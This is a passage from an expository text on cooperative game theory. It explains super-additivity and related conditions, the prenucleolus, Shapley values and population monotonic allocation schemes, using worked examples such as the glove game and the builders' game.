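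One such function subtracts the same constant c from every excess. This leaves their order unchanged, so the prenucleolus stays the same. If c is large enough, some division of v(N) leaves no coalition with a positive excess after the subtraction, and Huberman's argument works again. A coalition S with more than one member then counts as essential if, for every way of splitting it into k groups T,

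v(S) > Σ v(T) − (k − 1)c.

In Dornai's example, the smallest c that works is 1. The pair 12 now qualifies because its worth of 0 is more than 0 − 1, but the pair 23 still does not because its worth is only −1. The single players and the pairs 12 and 13 are enough to find the correct prenucleolus, (2, −1, 1).

Dornai and Pintér also apply their theorem to the per-capita prenucleolus, which divides each coalition's excess by the number of members in the coalition. A shortfall of 6 counts as 1 per member in a group of six, but 3 per member in a pair. This division does not change which excesses are positive, so the adapted core is the same as the ordinary core, and the theorem applies whenever the core is not empty.

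For games with an empty core, c is hard to find. Dornai and Pintér obtain the smallest c by solving a minimisation problem with one condition for every coalition, but essential coalitions were meant to shorten such long lists. A larger c also works and may be easier to find, but more coalitions may then count as essential.

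## Super-additivity: the definition, the case for it, and similar conditions

Essentiality compares what all the players earn together with what they earn alone. Super-additivity also covers the coalitions in between. A game is super-additive if

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T with no member in common.

The condition concerns only the groups' total earnings and leaves open how the members share them. With three players there are six possible mergers, and in the builders' game all six produce a gain:

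| Merger | Earnings apart | Earnings together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 42 | 12 |
| 1 with 3 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 2 with 3 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 68 | 18 |
| 1 with 23 | 10 + 68 = 78 | 96 | 18 |
| 2 with 13 | 20 + 64 = 84 | 96 | 12 |
| 3 with 12 | 30 + 42 = 72 | 96 | 24 |

The condition for two groups also covers mergers of three or more, because the groups can merge one at a time without losing anything at any step. If a game lists costs instead of earnings, the inequality is reversed. The municipalities' water plants satisfy the reversed inequality, since no two groups pay more for a joint plant than for separate ones.

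To count the inequalities for n players, note that each player can be in S, in T or in neither, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. S is empty in 2ⁿ of them and T is empty in 2ⁿ, with one arrangement in which both are empty. Removing these leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1. Each merger appears twice in this count, because swapping S and T changes nothing, so the number of inequalities is

(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / 2.

This is 6 for three players, 25 for four and 28,501 for ten.

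Checking super-additivity involves many inequalities, but a modeller who can assume it may have far fewer worths to write down. In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm need to list only the essential coalitions. Any other coalition earns the highest total it can get by splitting into groups on the list. For example, two delivery firms in different cities save nothing by pooling their trucks, so nobody has to plan joint routes for them.

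The short list may omit v(N), and finding v(N) then means searching through the ways to split up all the players. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding from such a list whether the core is non-empty is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. If the list includes v(N), the question becomes easy.

### The argument that a merger cannot lose

The usual case for super-additivity is that a merged group can always carry on as its parts did before. In Conitzer and Sandholm's words, it can "coordinate by choosing not to coordinate". The argument has four steps:

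1. S has a plan that earns v(S), and T has a plan that earns v(T).
2. After merging, the players can carry out both plans.
3. Each plan earns as much as it did before the merger.
4. The merged group's worth is the most it can earn, so it is at least v(S) + v(T).

Steps 1 and 4 follow from defining a coalition's worth as the most its members can earn, while steps 2 and 3 depend on the situation the game describes.

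Step 2 assumes that the merger is allowed, which competition law may prevent, and that the two plans are compatible. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Coalitional Game Theory*, consider super-additivity justified when coalitions can always work without interfering with one another. Suppose that S and T each need the only crane in town. Either group could earn its worth if it got the crane, but both could not, whether or not they merged, so the merger does not cause the shortfall. The problem is that v(S) and v(T) are fixed numbers, although what each group earns depends on whether the other has the crane.

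Step 3 assumes that merging costs nothing, that the members work as well as before, and that outsiders treat the merged group as they treated its parts. Because of the first assumption, the *New Palgrave* dictionary's entry on cooperative games calls super-additivity reasonable in a world without transaction costs. The assumption about outsiders is easier to miss because the characteristic function does not represent their actions.

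A defender of super-additivity might reply that the players can avoid these problems by signing an agreement to merge and then acting exactly as before. In a game with transferable utility, however, the members of a coalition also pool their earnings, so this defence works only if the pooling does no harm. Aumann and Dreze point out that pooling can itself make a difference. The law may restrict transfers of money, or the transfers may be costly. Two farmers who share their proceeds may each work with less care.

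### Deriving super-additivity from a strategic game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need this argument, because super-additivity follows from the way they calculated worths. They began with a strategic game, which lists each player's possible strategies and the payoffs from every combination of them. In symbols, the total that S can guarantee against all the outsiders together is

v(S) = max over p of [ min over r of the total payoff to S ],

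where p is a joint plan for the members of S and r is a joint plan for the outsiders. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so v(N) is simply the highest total payoff in the game.

To prove that v is super-additive, let p be a plan that guarantees S at least v(S), and let q be a plan that guarantees T at least v(T). Suppose that the merged group plays p and q together. Since p works whatever the players outside S do, S earns at least v(S) when T plays q, regardless of what the remaining players do. T earns at least v(T) for the same reason. The merged group can therefore guarantee itself at least v(S) + v(T), so its best guarantee, v(S ∪ T), is at least that much.

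The merged group's best guarantee may well be higher. S and T no longer try to hurt each other. The remaining outsiders can carry out only one plan at a time, and the plan that hurts S most may not be the one that hurts T most. The merged group can also coordinate in ways that neither S nor T could alone.

The premises of the earlier argument hold automatically here. The merged players keep their strategies and payoffs and can play any combination of those strategies, so merging does not itself reduce their payoffs, and no plan interferes with another. The outsiders cannot become more hostile, because the calculation already assumes that they do as much harm as they can.

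*Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate* (Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2003) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Three players each choose A or B at the same time. Everyone gets 1 if the number of players who choose B is even, and 0 if it is odd.

Suppose first that the players cannot choose at random. Whatever player 1 chooses, the others can make the number of Bs odd, so player 1 can guarantee nothing. A pair can guarantee nothing either, because the third player can do the same. All three players together can choose A and get 3.

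Von Neumann and Morgenstern let players choose at random, which changes the result. If player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the number of Bs is even with probability 1/2 whatever the others do, so player 1's expected payoff is 1/2. The others can also toss a coin, so player 1 cannot guarantee more. By the same reasoning, a pair can guarantee an expected total of 1.

| Coalition | Worth without random choice | Worth with random choice |
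|---|---|---|
| One player | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two players | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

In this game, players 1 and 2 can each guarantee an expected 1/2 by tossing a coin. If they merge and follow the proof's plan, both still toss coins and expect 1/2 each, or 1 in total. They cannot guarantee more while player 3 may oppose them. If player 3 joins them, three coin tosses would give an expected total of 1.5, but they can all choose A instead and get 3.

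The games in both columns of the table are super-additive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this for every game they derived with random choice, and Carpente and colleagues proved it for every game derived without random choice. The version without random choice suits situations in which players cannot sensibly gamble on a joint plan or do not value a gamble at its average payoff.

Conversely, every super-additive game comes from some strategic game in this way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a construction of this kind, in which each player names a coalition that includes them. A coalition forms if all its members name it, and they then share its worth equally. Anyone whose coalition does not form gets their stand-alone worth.

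Under these rules, the members of S can guarantee v(S) by all naming S. They can't guarantee more. If every outsider names only themselves, the members of S end up in one or more separate groups inside S, and by super-additivity these groups earn at most v(S) in total. The strategic game's characteristic function is therefore v. So a characteristic function describes what coalitions can guarantee in some strategic game exactly when it is super-additive.

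### The objection that outsiders would not do their worst

All three players in the A-or-B game always get the same payoff. To hold player 1 to 1/2, players 2 and 3 would have to accept 1/2 themselves, though they would rather have 1. The calculation assumes that they might do this anyway.

Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, objects that there is no reason to expect outsiders to be so "bloodthirsty", and gives the example of two competing firms. Suppose the market price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm chooses the output that is best for it given the other's output, each produces 4 and earns 16. If they acted as one, they could produce 6 and earn 36 in total. But either firm could produce 12, which would push the price to zero and leave its rival with nothing. Each firm's guaranteed worth is therefore 0.

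On these numbers, the firms seem to gain 36 by cooperating, and the core contains every division of the 36 that gives neither firm a negative payoff, such as 5 for the first firm and 31 for the second. But if the first firm broke off talks, it could expect to earn 16 in ordinary competition, because its rival would earn nothing by flooding the market. Ray concludes that no agreement can hold if it gives a firm less than 16. Cooperation then adds only 4 to the 32 that the firms would earn as competitors.

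The *New Palgrave* entry makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that the calculation can overlook how much the outsiders would lose by harming the coalition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew of the problem. In a zero-sum game, the outsiders gain whatever the coalition loses, but Ray quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as saying that in other games the outsiders' natural wish is to raise their own payoff. They replied that a threat to inflict losses can be useful even if carrying it out is not, because it may induce the other side to pay compensation. They admitted that this did not justify their method, and said the real justification would be "success in examples".

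Assuming the worst from outsiders is reasonable when they can commit to carrying out threats. When they can't, it makes more sense to calculate a coalition's worth from what outsiders would do in their own interest. The proof of super-additivity then no longer works, because outsiders may respond differently to a merged group than to its separate parts. The proof therefore shows only that a merger never lowers what a group can guarantee itself in the worst case, and doesn't rule out real mergers that lose money.

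### Conditions that super-additivity implies

In a zero-monotonic game, each new member adds at least their stand-alone worth:

v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}) for every coalition S without player i.

This is super-additivity with one of the merging groups limited to a single player, so every super-additive game is zero-monotonic. Kroupa calls the condition weak super-additivity. With three players the two conditions are the same, because two groups with no member in common can't both have more than one member.

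The difference appears with four players, when one pair can merge with another. Let every player alone have worth 0 and every larger coalition have worth 1. Adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, so the game is zero-monotonic. But it is not super-additive, because players 1 and 2 earn 1, players 3 and 4 earn 1, and all four together also earn only 1. A modeller could arrive at this game from a single prize of 1 that any two people can claim, by giving each pair the worth it would have with no rival claim. The two pairs could not both earn their worth even if they stayed apart, just as with the groups that both need the crane.

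With ten players, super-additivity requires 28,501 inequalities. Zero-monotonicity requires 5,065 of these, omitting the 23,436 for mergers in which both groups have at least two members.

Plain monotonicity, under which a coalition's worth never falls when someone joins, needs one more assumption. If the game is super-additive and player i's stand-alone worth is not negative, then

v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}) ≥ v(S).

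A super-additive game is therefore monotonic if no player has a negative stand-alone worth. The condition is also necessary, because a player with a negative stand-alone worth lowers the worth of the empty coalition by joining it. Suppose that player 1 loses 5 alone, player 2 earns 10 alone, and the two earn 6 together. They gain by merging, since their separate worths total 5, but player 2's coalition drops from 10 to 6 when player 1 joins. In a zero-normalised game every stand-alone worth is zero, so every super-additive game becomes monotonic once the stand-alone worths are subtracted.

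Super-additivity also implies cohesiveness, which means that the players cannot raise their total value above v(N) by splitting up. This is because merging the groups of any partition one at a time into the grand coalition never lowers their total value.

Cohesiveness does not imply super-additivity, because it allows losses within smaller coalitions. Lindahl (2017), in the textbook *Cooperative Games*, gives an example with three players. Player 1 earns 0 alone, players 2 and 3 earn 2 each, every pair earns 3, and all three earn 5. If the players split up, they earn the most when player 2 or player 3 works alone and the other two form a pair. This gives 2 + 3 = 5, which equals v(N), so the game is cohesive. But it is not super-additive, because players 2 and 3 earn a total of 4 separately and only 3 as a pair.

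Lindahl's game is not zero-monotonic either, because player 3 adds only 1 to player 2 but could earn 2 alone. The four-player prize game is zero-monotonic but not cohesive, because two pairs earn more than the grand coalition. So neither condition implies the other. Even together, they do not imply super-additivity if there are at least five players. Suppose five players earn 0 alone, 1 in any group of two to four, and 2 all together. This game is cohesive because no partition earns more than 2, and zero-monotonic because players earn 0 alone and adding one never lowers a coalition's worth. But it is not super-additive, because players 1 and 2 earn 1 as a pair, as do players 3 and 4, while all four together earn only 1.

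### Conditions that imply super-additivity

A subgame is the part of a game that concerns one coalition and the smaller coalitions inside it. A game is totally balanced if every subgame, including the whole game, has a non-empty core. Every totally balanced game is super-additive. If S and T are coalitions with no member in common, the subgame of S ∪ T has a core division, which gives S at least v(S) and T at least v(T). The division adds up to v(S ∪ T), so v(S ∪ T) is at least v(S) + v(T).

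The converse fails with three players. In another strategic game from Carpente and colleagues, any two players can choose strategies that pay them 1 each, whatever the third player does. No combination of strategies pays all three players more than 2 in total, and no player can guarantee anything alone. Every pair and the grand coalition are therefore worth 2. The game is super-additive, like every game derived in this way, but its core is empty. Apart from the unit, it is the same as Narahari's version 4, where any two of three players can divide 300.

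Ray gives a general version in which each player earns 0 alone, each pair earns a positive amount a, and all three players earn b. The game is super-additive if b is at least a, but a weight of 1/2 on each pair shows that it is balanced only if b is at least 1.5a. If b is at least a but less than 1.5a, the game is super-additive but has an empty core.

A non-empty core does not ensure super-additivity. Ray writes that it does, but the argument compares v(N) only with partitions of all the players, so it proves only that the game is cohesive. Lindahl's game is a counterexample. The division (1, 2, 2) is in its core because it gives each player at least their stand-alone worth and each pair at least 3, yet players 2 and 3 lose by merging. The subgame of players 2 and 3 has an empty core, so the game is not totally balanced.

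Convexity is stronger still. Andreescu and Šunić (2007), in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*, define it by the inequality

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all coalitions S and T,

whether or not S and T have members in common. This is equivalent to the requirement that a player's marginal contribution never fall as the coalition grows. If S and T have no member in common, v(S ∩ T) is 0 and the inequality becomes super-additivity. Convex games are also totally balanced, because Lloyd Shapley proved that every convex game has a non-empty core, and every subgame of a convex game is convex.

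Many ordinary situations are super-additive without being convex. Lindahl describes a factory whose workers can produce nothing without its machines, and where each extra worker adds less than the one before. Suppose the owner produces 10 with one worker and 16 with two. Merging groups never lowers their total output, because workers without the owner produce nothing and can only add to what the owner's group produces. But the first worker adds 10 and the second adds only 6, and convexity rules out such diminishing returns. Ray's example of a convex game is a group that pays for a public good. Each new member benefits from the good without leaving less of it for the others, so larger groups have more reason to spend money on it.

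The builders' game is not convex either, because builder 1 adds 34 to builder 3 but only 28 to builders 2 and 3. Andreescu and Šunić give a test for three players that reduces to two requirements. Each pair must earn at least what its members earn alone, and for each player k, with i and j as the other two,

v(N) + v(k) ≥ v(ik) + v(jk).

With builder 3 as player k, the left side is 96 + 30 = 126 and the right side is 64 + 68 = 132, so the game is not convex. It would be convex if all three builders together earned 6 more. The game is already totally balanced, because its core is non-empty and every pair gains by cooperating.

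### Hyperadditive games

Bahel (2019), in *Hyperadditive Games and Applications to Networks or Matching Problems*, defines a class of games between the convex and the super-additive ones. All worths in these games are non-negative. The definition asks whether the game stays super-additive as players leave one at a time, each with a payment equal to their marginal contribution to the grand coalition:

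mᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

The players who remain can still hire player i for the price mᵢ. A coalition S of remaining players therefore earns either its original worth or what it would earn with player i, minus the price, whichever is more:

vⁱ(S) = max( v(S), v(S ∪ {i}) − mᵢ ).

Another player then leaves this new game on the same terms, and so on. The original game is hyperadditive if it and every game reached in this way are super-additive, whatever order the players leave in.

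If builder 1 leaves with 28, builder 3 can earn 30 alone or 64 − 28 = 36 by hiring builder 1. Builder 2 would keep only 42 − 28 = 14 after hiring builder 1, so builder 2 works alone and earns 20. Builders 2 and 3 earn a total of 56 separately and 68 together, so the game between them is super-additive. The remaining game is also super-additive if builder 2 or builder 3 leaves first, so the builders' game is hyperadditive, though not convex.

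Five-player majority voting is super-additive but not hyperadditive. A coalition is worth 1 if it has at least three voters and 0 otherwise. Each voter's marginal contribution to the grand coalition is 0, because the other four still form a majority. A voter who leaves therefore receives 0, and the remaining voters can hire that voter for nothing. Any two of the remaining four can then form a majority of three, so every coalition of two or more is worth 1. This is the four-player prize game, in which two disjoint pairs lose by merging.

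Bahel proved that every convex game with non-negative worths is hyperadditive and that every hyperadditive game has a non-empty core. For each order of departure, the payments to the departing players add up to v(N). Averaging each player's payments over all orders gives a division that Bahel calls the average marginal value. It is in the core of any hyperadditive game and equals the Shapley value in convex games. For the builders, the average marginal value is (21, 28, 47) and the Shapley value is (22, 29, 45).

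The class includes many games that are not convex, among them those in which some player is needed for every positive worth, as the factory owner is. With three players and non-negative worths, a game is hyperadditive exactly when it is super-additive and has a non-empty core. If the worths of the single builders and the pairs stay the same, v(N) alone therefore determines which conditions the builders' game meets:

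| Condition | Lowest v(N) that meets it |
|---|---|
| Cohesive, zero-monotonic and super-additive | 84 |
| Totally balanced and hyperadditive | 87 |
| Convex | 102 |

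## Does joining a coalition ever lower a member's payoff?

Super-additivity compares the total earnings of groups, but people often restate it as a promise to individuals: joining a coalition never lowers its members' payoffs. That sentence can mean at least four things:

- When two coalitions merge, they can divide their joint earnings so that nobody is worse off than before.
- No player ends up with less than their stand-alone worth.
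- Once the players have fixed a rule for dividing earnings, no member's payoff falls when others join.
- Players who merge into a single bargaining unit get at least as much between them as they would by bargaining separately.

In a super-additive game, the claim about merging coalitions is always true. The claim about stand-alone worths is true for the Shapley value and some other rules, but not all. The claims about fixed rules and bargaining units are false.

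### A merger can leave everyone at least as well off

Suppose that two coalitions S and T, with no members in common, have divided v(S) and v(T) among their respective members and then merge. The game is super-additive exactly when, for every such S and T, the merged coalition can divide v(S ∪ T) so that everyone gets at least their old payoff.

To prove this, let g be the gain from the merger:

g = v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T).

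If g is zero or more, the merged coalition can pay all its members their old payoffs and divide g equally among them. These payments add up to v(S) + v(T) + g, which equals v(S ∪ T), and nobody gets less than before. If g is negative, the old payoffs add up to more than the merged coalition earns, so every division pays somebody less than before. Super-additivity means that g is never negative.

The proof works however S and T divided their earnings before the merger, because it uses only their totals. Suppose builders 1 and 2 work as a pair and split their 42 into 16 and 26, while builder 3 earns 30 alone. All three together earn 96, a gain of 24. If they share the gain equally, each gets 8 more, and their payoffs become 24, 34 and 38.

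Nobody has lost anything, but builders 1 and 3 now get 62 between them and could earn 64 as a pair. The theorem applies only to how payoffs compare with what the players had before the merger, so some of them might still do better in a different coalition.

Players can also form the grand coalition by joining one at a time, without anyone's payoff falling. Existing members keep their payoffs, and each newcomer gets their whole marginal contribution, which under super-additivity is at least their stand-alone worth. However, the payoffs depend on the order of arrival. Builder 3, for example, gets 54 by arriving last but only 30 by arriving first. Ensuring that no one loses is much harder when payoffs can depend only on who is in the coalition and not on the order in which they joined.

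### Payoffs no lower than the stand-alone worth

For the Shapley value, the claim about stand-alone worths follows from zero-monotonicity. In a zero-monotonic game, every marginal contribution of player i is at least v({i}). Player i's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, so it is also at least v({i}), which makes the Shapley value an imputation. The same argument works within any smaller coalition, because its subgame is also zero-monotonic. A player who has been working alone therefore never loses by joining a coalition that divides its worth by the Shapley value.

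If a game is zero-monotonic, as every super-additive game is, the Shapley value gives each player at least what they would earn alone. The four-player prize game is zero-monotonic but not super-additive, and its Shapley value still gives each player 1/4 instead of the 0 they would earn alone.

Even zero-monotonicity is not necessary, because a player's high contributions to some coalitions can make up for low contributions to others. In Lindahl's three-player game, player 3 earns 2 alone and adds only 1 by joining player 2 but 3 by joining player 1. The Shapley value is (1, 2, 2), so nobody gets less than they would alone. Without any such condition, the claim can fail, as it did in the game where only players 1 and 2 could earn anything and player 3's Shapley value was −5/3.

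Whether joining lowers a member's payoff also depends on the division rule. Even in the super-additive water-plant game, dividing the cost equally would charge municipality E more than its own plant would cost.

The kernel and the prekernel, which balance the claims of each pair of players, also respect stand-alone worths in zero-monotonic games. For a division x of v(N), let sᵢⱼ(x) be the highest excess, v(S) − x(S), among the coalitions that contain player i but not player j. It measures how much player i could hope to gain without j's help. The prekernel consists of the divisions of v(N) for which

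sᵢⱼ(x) = sⱼᵢ(x) for every two players i and j.

For the builders, (22, 26, 48) is in the prekernel because sᵢⱼ(x) is −6 for every pair.

The kernel contains only imputations, and it allows one exception to the balance. Player i may have a stronger claim than player j if j gets only v({j}), since no imputation gives j less.

Sudhölter and Peleg (2000), in *The Positive Prekernel of a Cooperative Game*, note that the kernel and the prekernel coincide in every zero-monotonic game, a result they credit to a 1979 paper by Michael Maschler and others. One of their own proofs shows why the prekernel never pays players less than their stand-alone worths in these games:

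1. Suppose that x pays player k less than k's smallest marginal contribution. Adding k to a coalition then raises its worth by more than its payoff, so the coalition's excess rises.
2. Every coalition with the highest excess must therefore include k.
3. This highest excess is positive, because k alone already has a positive excess. The grand coalition's excess is 0, so any coalition with the highest excess leaves out some player l.
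4. Player k therefore has a stronger claim against l than l has against k, and x is not in the prekernel.

In a zero-monotonic game, k's smallest marginal contribution is v({k}), so every division in the prekernel pays k at least that much.

The prenucleolus is always in the prekernel, so in zero-monotonic games it is an imputation and equals the nucleolus. Dornai's example, in which the prenucleolus gives player 2 a payoff of −1, is not zero-monotonic, because player 3 earns 0 alone but −1 with player 2.

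### A newcomer can lower an existing member's payoff

A player's stand-alone worth is a low standard for judging a payoff. Someone who already belongs to a coalition is more likely to compare a new payoff with the current one, and the new payoff can be lower even in a very simple super-additive game.

Suppose a pair of gloves sells for 1 and a single glove sells for nothing. Player L1 owns a left glove and R owns a right glove. Together they earn 1, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. A second owner of a left glove, L2, now joins. The three still have only one right glove, so they still earn 1.

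In the new game, L1 makes a contribution only by arriving after R and before L2. This happens in one of the six orders, so L1 gets 1/6. L2 also gets 1/6, and R gets the remaining 2/3. Çiftçi, Borm and Hamers (2006), in *Population Monotonic Path Schemes for Simple Games*, tabulate the Shapley values of this game and its subgames:

| Coalition | L1 | L2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and R | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
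| L2 and R | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L1 and L2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All three | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

L1's payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when L2 joins, even though the coalition earns no less than before. L2 offers the same thing as L1, so R no longer needs L1 to make a sale. L2's arrival helps R and harms L1, just as a new supplier helps buyers and harms existing suppliers.

The players could protect L1 by giving L1 and R their old 1/2 each and L2 nothing. This division lowers nobody's payoff, and the theorem about mergers guarantees that such a division exists. But L2 and R together get only 1/2, when they could earn 1 as a pair. If L2 offered R 3/4 and kept 1/4, both would be better off. The only division in the core gives everything to R, so L1 could lose the entire 1/2.

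### Allocation schemes in which no payoff falls

The Shapley value fails in the glove game, but some other rule might succeed. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, turned this into a precise question. Write pᵢ(S) for the payoff of player i when coalition S forms. A population monotonic allocation scheme is a table of such payoffs, for every coalition and every member, that meets two conditions:

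- The payoffs of the members of S add up to v(S), for every coalition S.
- If S is part of a larger coalition T, then pᵢ(S) ≤ pᵢ(T) for every member i of S.

Moretti (2023) points out in *On the existence of population monotonic allocation schemes for families of operations research games* that the three-player glove game has exactly one such scheme. It gives R the entire 1 in every coalition that can sell a pair. L2's arrival never lowers L1's payoff, because that payoff is already 0. This is an odd way to divide the 1 when only L1 and R are present, because their positions in that two-player game are identical. The scheme pays them unequally only because another left glove might arrive later.

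A population monotonic scheme gives the members of each coalition S payoffs that lie in the core of their subgame. If T is a smaller group within S, its members get at least as much in S as they do in T, where their payoffs add up to v(T), so T cannot do better by leaving S. Every game with such a scheme is therefore totally balanced, and hence super-additive.

With three players, total balance is also sufficient. Any core division of v(N) gives each pair at least the pair's worth and each player at least their stand-alone worth. A pair's worth therefore lies between the sum of its members' stand-alone worths and the sum of their payoffs in the grand coalition. The pair can then divide its worth so that each member gets at least their stand-alone worth and at most their payoff in the grand coalition.

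Suppose that the builders' game is as before, except that all three builders together earn 90 instead of 96. The game is still totally balanced. The table shows the Shapley value of each coalition next to a population monotonic scheme:

| Coalition | Shapley value | A population monotonic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (16, 26, –) | (19, 23, –) |
| 1 and 3 | (22, –, 42) | (19, –, 45) |
| 2 and 3 | (–, 29, 39) | (–, 23, 45) |
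| All three | (20, 27, 43) | (20, 24, 46) |

Under the Shapley value, builder 1 loses 2 when builder 2 joins the pair {1, 3}, and builder 2 loses 2 when builder 1 joins the pair {2, 3}. Under the other scheme, every builder gains 1 when a pair becomes a group of three. In the original game, with v(N) = 96, the Shapley value is (22, 29, 45) and no builder loses when another joins. If v(N) were any lower, builder 1 would get less than the 22 earned in the pair with builder 3.

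### Two left gloves and two right gloves

With four players, a totally balanced game may have no population monotonic scheme. Suppose L1 and L2 each own a left glove, and R1 and R2 each own a right glove. The four together earn 2, and the core contains the division that gives everyone 1/2.

Now consider the group L1, L2 and R1. This is the three-player glove game, and its only core division gives R1 the entire 1. Since a population monotonic scheme must choose a core division for each coalition, it must pay R1 exactly 1 in this group. By the same reasoning, each of the other players must get 1 in the group where they have the only glove of their kind:

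| Group | Player who must get 1 |
|---|---|
| L1, L2, R1 | R1 |
| L1, L2, R2 | R2 |
| L1, R1, R2 | L1 |
| L2, R1, R2 | L2 |

No payoff may fall when the fourth player joins, so each of the four players must get at least 1 in the grand coalition. Their payoffs must then total at least 4, but the grand coalition is worth only 2, so no population monotonic scheme exists.

Sprumont proved that the same problem affects every market of this kind with at least two sellers and two buyers, if every buyer-seller pair could gain by trading. Under any rule for dividing the gains, some trader loses in at least one case where the market grows, even though these markets are always super-additive and always have a core division.

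### Convex games always have such a scheme

The glove owners lose when newcomers who can replace them join. Convexity rules this out by requiring that a player's marginal contribution never fall as the coalition grows. One population monotonic scheme for a convex game puts all the players in a fixed order and gives each member of a coalition their marginal contribution to the members who come before them.

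The payments add up to the coalition's worth. If the coalition grows, the group of players who come before player i either stays the same or gains members. By convexity, i's contribution to that group is at least as high as before, so i's payoff does not fall.

Each order gives one scheme. The average of these schemes over all orders is also a scheme, because each coalition's payoffs still add up to its worth and no member's payoff falls as the coalition grows. Each order of a coalition's members appears equally often among the orders of the whole group, so the average scheme pays the members of every coalition their Shapley values for that coalition.

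Moretti gives an example with three players. Player 2 earns 3 alone and the others earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, players 1 and 3 earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 4, and all three earn 5. The game is convex, and both kinds of scheme work:

| Coalition | Payments in the order 1, 2, 3 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0, 3, –) | (0, 3, –) |
| 1 and 3 | (0, –, 1) | (1/2, –, 1/2) |
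| 2 and 3 | (–, 3, 1) | (–, 7/2, 1/2) |
| All three | (0, 3, 2) | (1/2, 7/2, 1) |

The three-player glove game shows that a game can have a population monotonic scheme without being convex. Convexity, however, gives players more freedom in choosing a scheme. Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels (2024) recall in *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-Games* that a game is convex exactly when every population monotonic scheme for a coalition and its subgroups can be extended to one for the whole game. L1 and R in the glove game can split their 1 equally when they play alone, but no population monotonic scheme for all three players contains this split.

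### A test based on working hours

Total balance does not guarantee that a game has a population monotonic scheme, while convexity is a stronger condition than necessary. Norde and Reijnierse (2000) found the exact condition in *A Dual Description of the Class of Games with a Population Monotonic Allocation Scheme*. They explain it by treating v(S) as coalition S's earnings from an hour of work.

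Suppose that players 1 and 2 work together for an hour, then players 2 and 3, and then players 3 and 4. They could rearrange the same hours so that players 1, 2 and 3 work together for one hour and players 2, 3 and 4 for another. Each player still works as long as before, but always in a larger coalition that includes their old one. If the game has a population monotonic scheme, each player earns at least as much in every rearranged hour, so total earnings cannot fall:

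v(123) + v(234) ≥ v(12) + v(23) + v(34).

Every rearrangement of this kind gives an inequality. Norde and Reijnierse proved that a game has a population monotonic scheme exactly when it satisfies all these inequalities. The conditions for a non-empty core are the special case in which everyone moves to the grand coalition.

The four-player glove game fails this test. With the players in the order L1, R1, L2, R2, each neighbouring pair earns 1, so the right side is 3. Each group of three also earns 1, so the left side is 2. The inequality does not include the worth of the grand coalition, so the game would have no population monotonic scheme even if the four players together earned 100.

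The conflict already arises when only L1 and R1 trade. L1 gets 0 if L2 joins them, and R1 gets 0 if R2 joins them. Since no payoff may fall when a player joins, L1 and R1 must both get 0 when they trade alone, but they have 1 to divide.

Sprumont had found an earlier test of this kind, but Norde and Reijnierse point out that it required checking infinitely many inequalities and gave no practical way to find them. Their method for deciding whether a proposed rearrangement is valid is to check, for each player, whether the hours in the old coalitions can flow into new coalitions that contain the old ones, like water through pipes of limited capacity.

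For four players, 60 inequalities are enough to guarantee that payoffs can be set so that no member loses when a coalition grows. Of these, 36 ensure total balance, including the 25 inequalities of super-additivity. A totally balanced game can still fail the other 24.

Norde and Reijnierse also asked what happens if all payoffs must be whole numbers, as when the players divide indivisible objects of equal value. If a four-player game has whole-number worths and a population monotonic scheme, it always has such a scheme with whole-number payoffs. But they found a seven-player game with whole-number worths that has population monotonic schemes, all of which involve fractions.

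### The nucleolus fails even in convex games

A game can have a population monotonic scheme even when a particular rule does not produce one. *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems* (Sonmez, 2014) shows this for the nucleolus, using a convex game with four players. Each player alone earns 0 and each pair earns 1. Players 2, 3 and 4 together earn 5, every other group of three earns 2, and all four together earn 6.

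Before player 4 joins, players 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable and split 2 equally, so each gets 2/3. After player 4 joins, players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 5 without player 1, so player 1 adds 1 to what they earn. The nucleolus splits this 1 equally between player 1 and the group of three, because an equal split minimises the larger of their two excesses. Player 1's payoff therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

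The Shapley value moves in the opposite direction. It gives player 1 a payoff of 3/4, because player 1 adds nothing when arriving first and 1 when arriving second, third or last. The nucleolus compares player 1 with the strongest group of opponents, while the Shapley value also counts the orders in which player 1 arrives earlier. That is why adding player 4, who makes players 2 and 3 much stronger, lowers player 1's payoff under the nucleolus and raises it under the Shapley value.

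The nucleolus does better in some special classes of games. Sonmez proves that it is population monotonic when airlines share the cost of a runway long enough for all of them, so a new airline never raises the fee that an existing airline pays.

Theorists have also designed rules to avoid falling payoffs. *The monoclus of a coalitional game* (2008) introduces rules similar to the nucleolus, but based on how much each player's payoff changes when a coalition grows rather than on coalitions' excesses. They produce a population monotonic scheme whenever the game has one. *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* also considers equality. It identifies the largest class of games in which one can choose a core division that no transfer from a richer to a poorer player could improve, and still keep payoffs from falling as players join. This class includes all convex games and some others.

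### Weaker forms of protection

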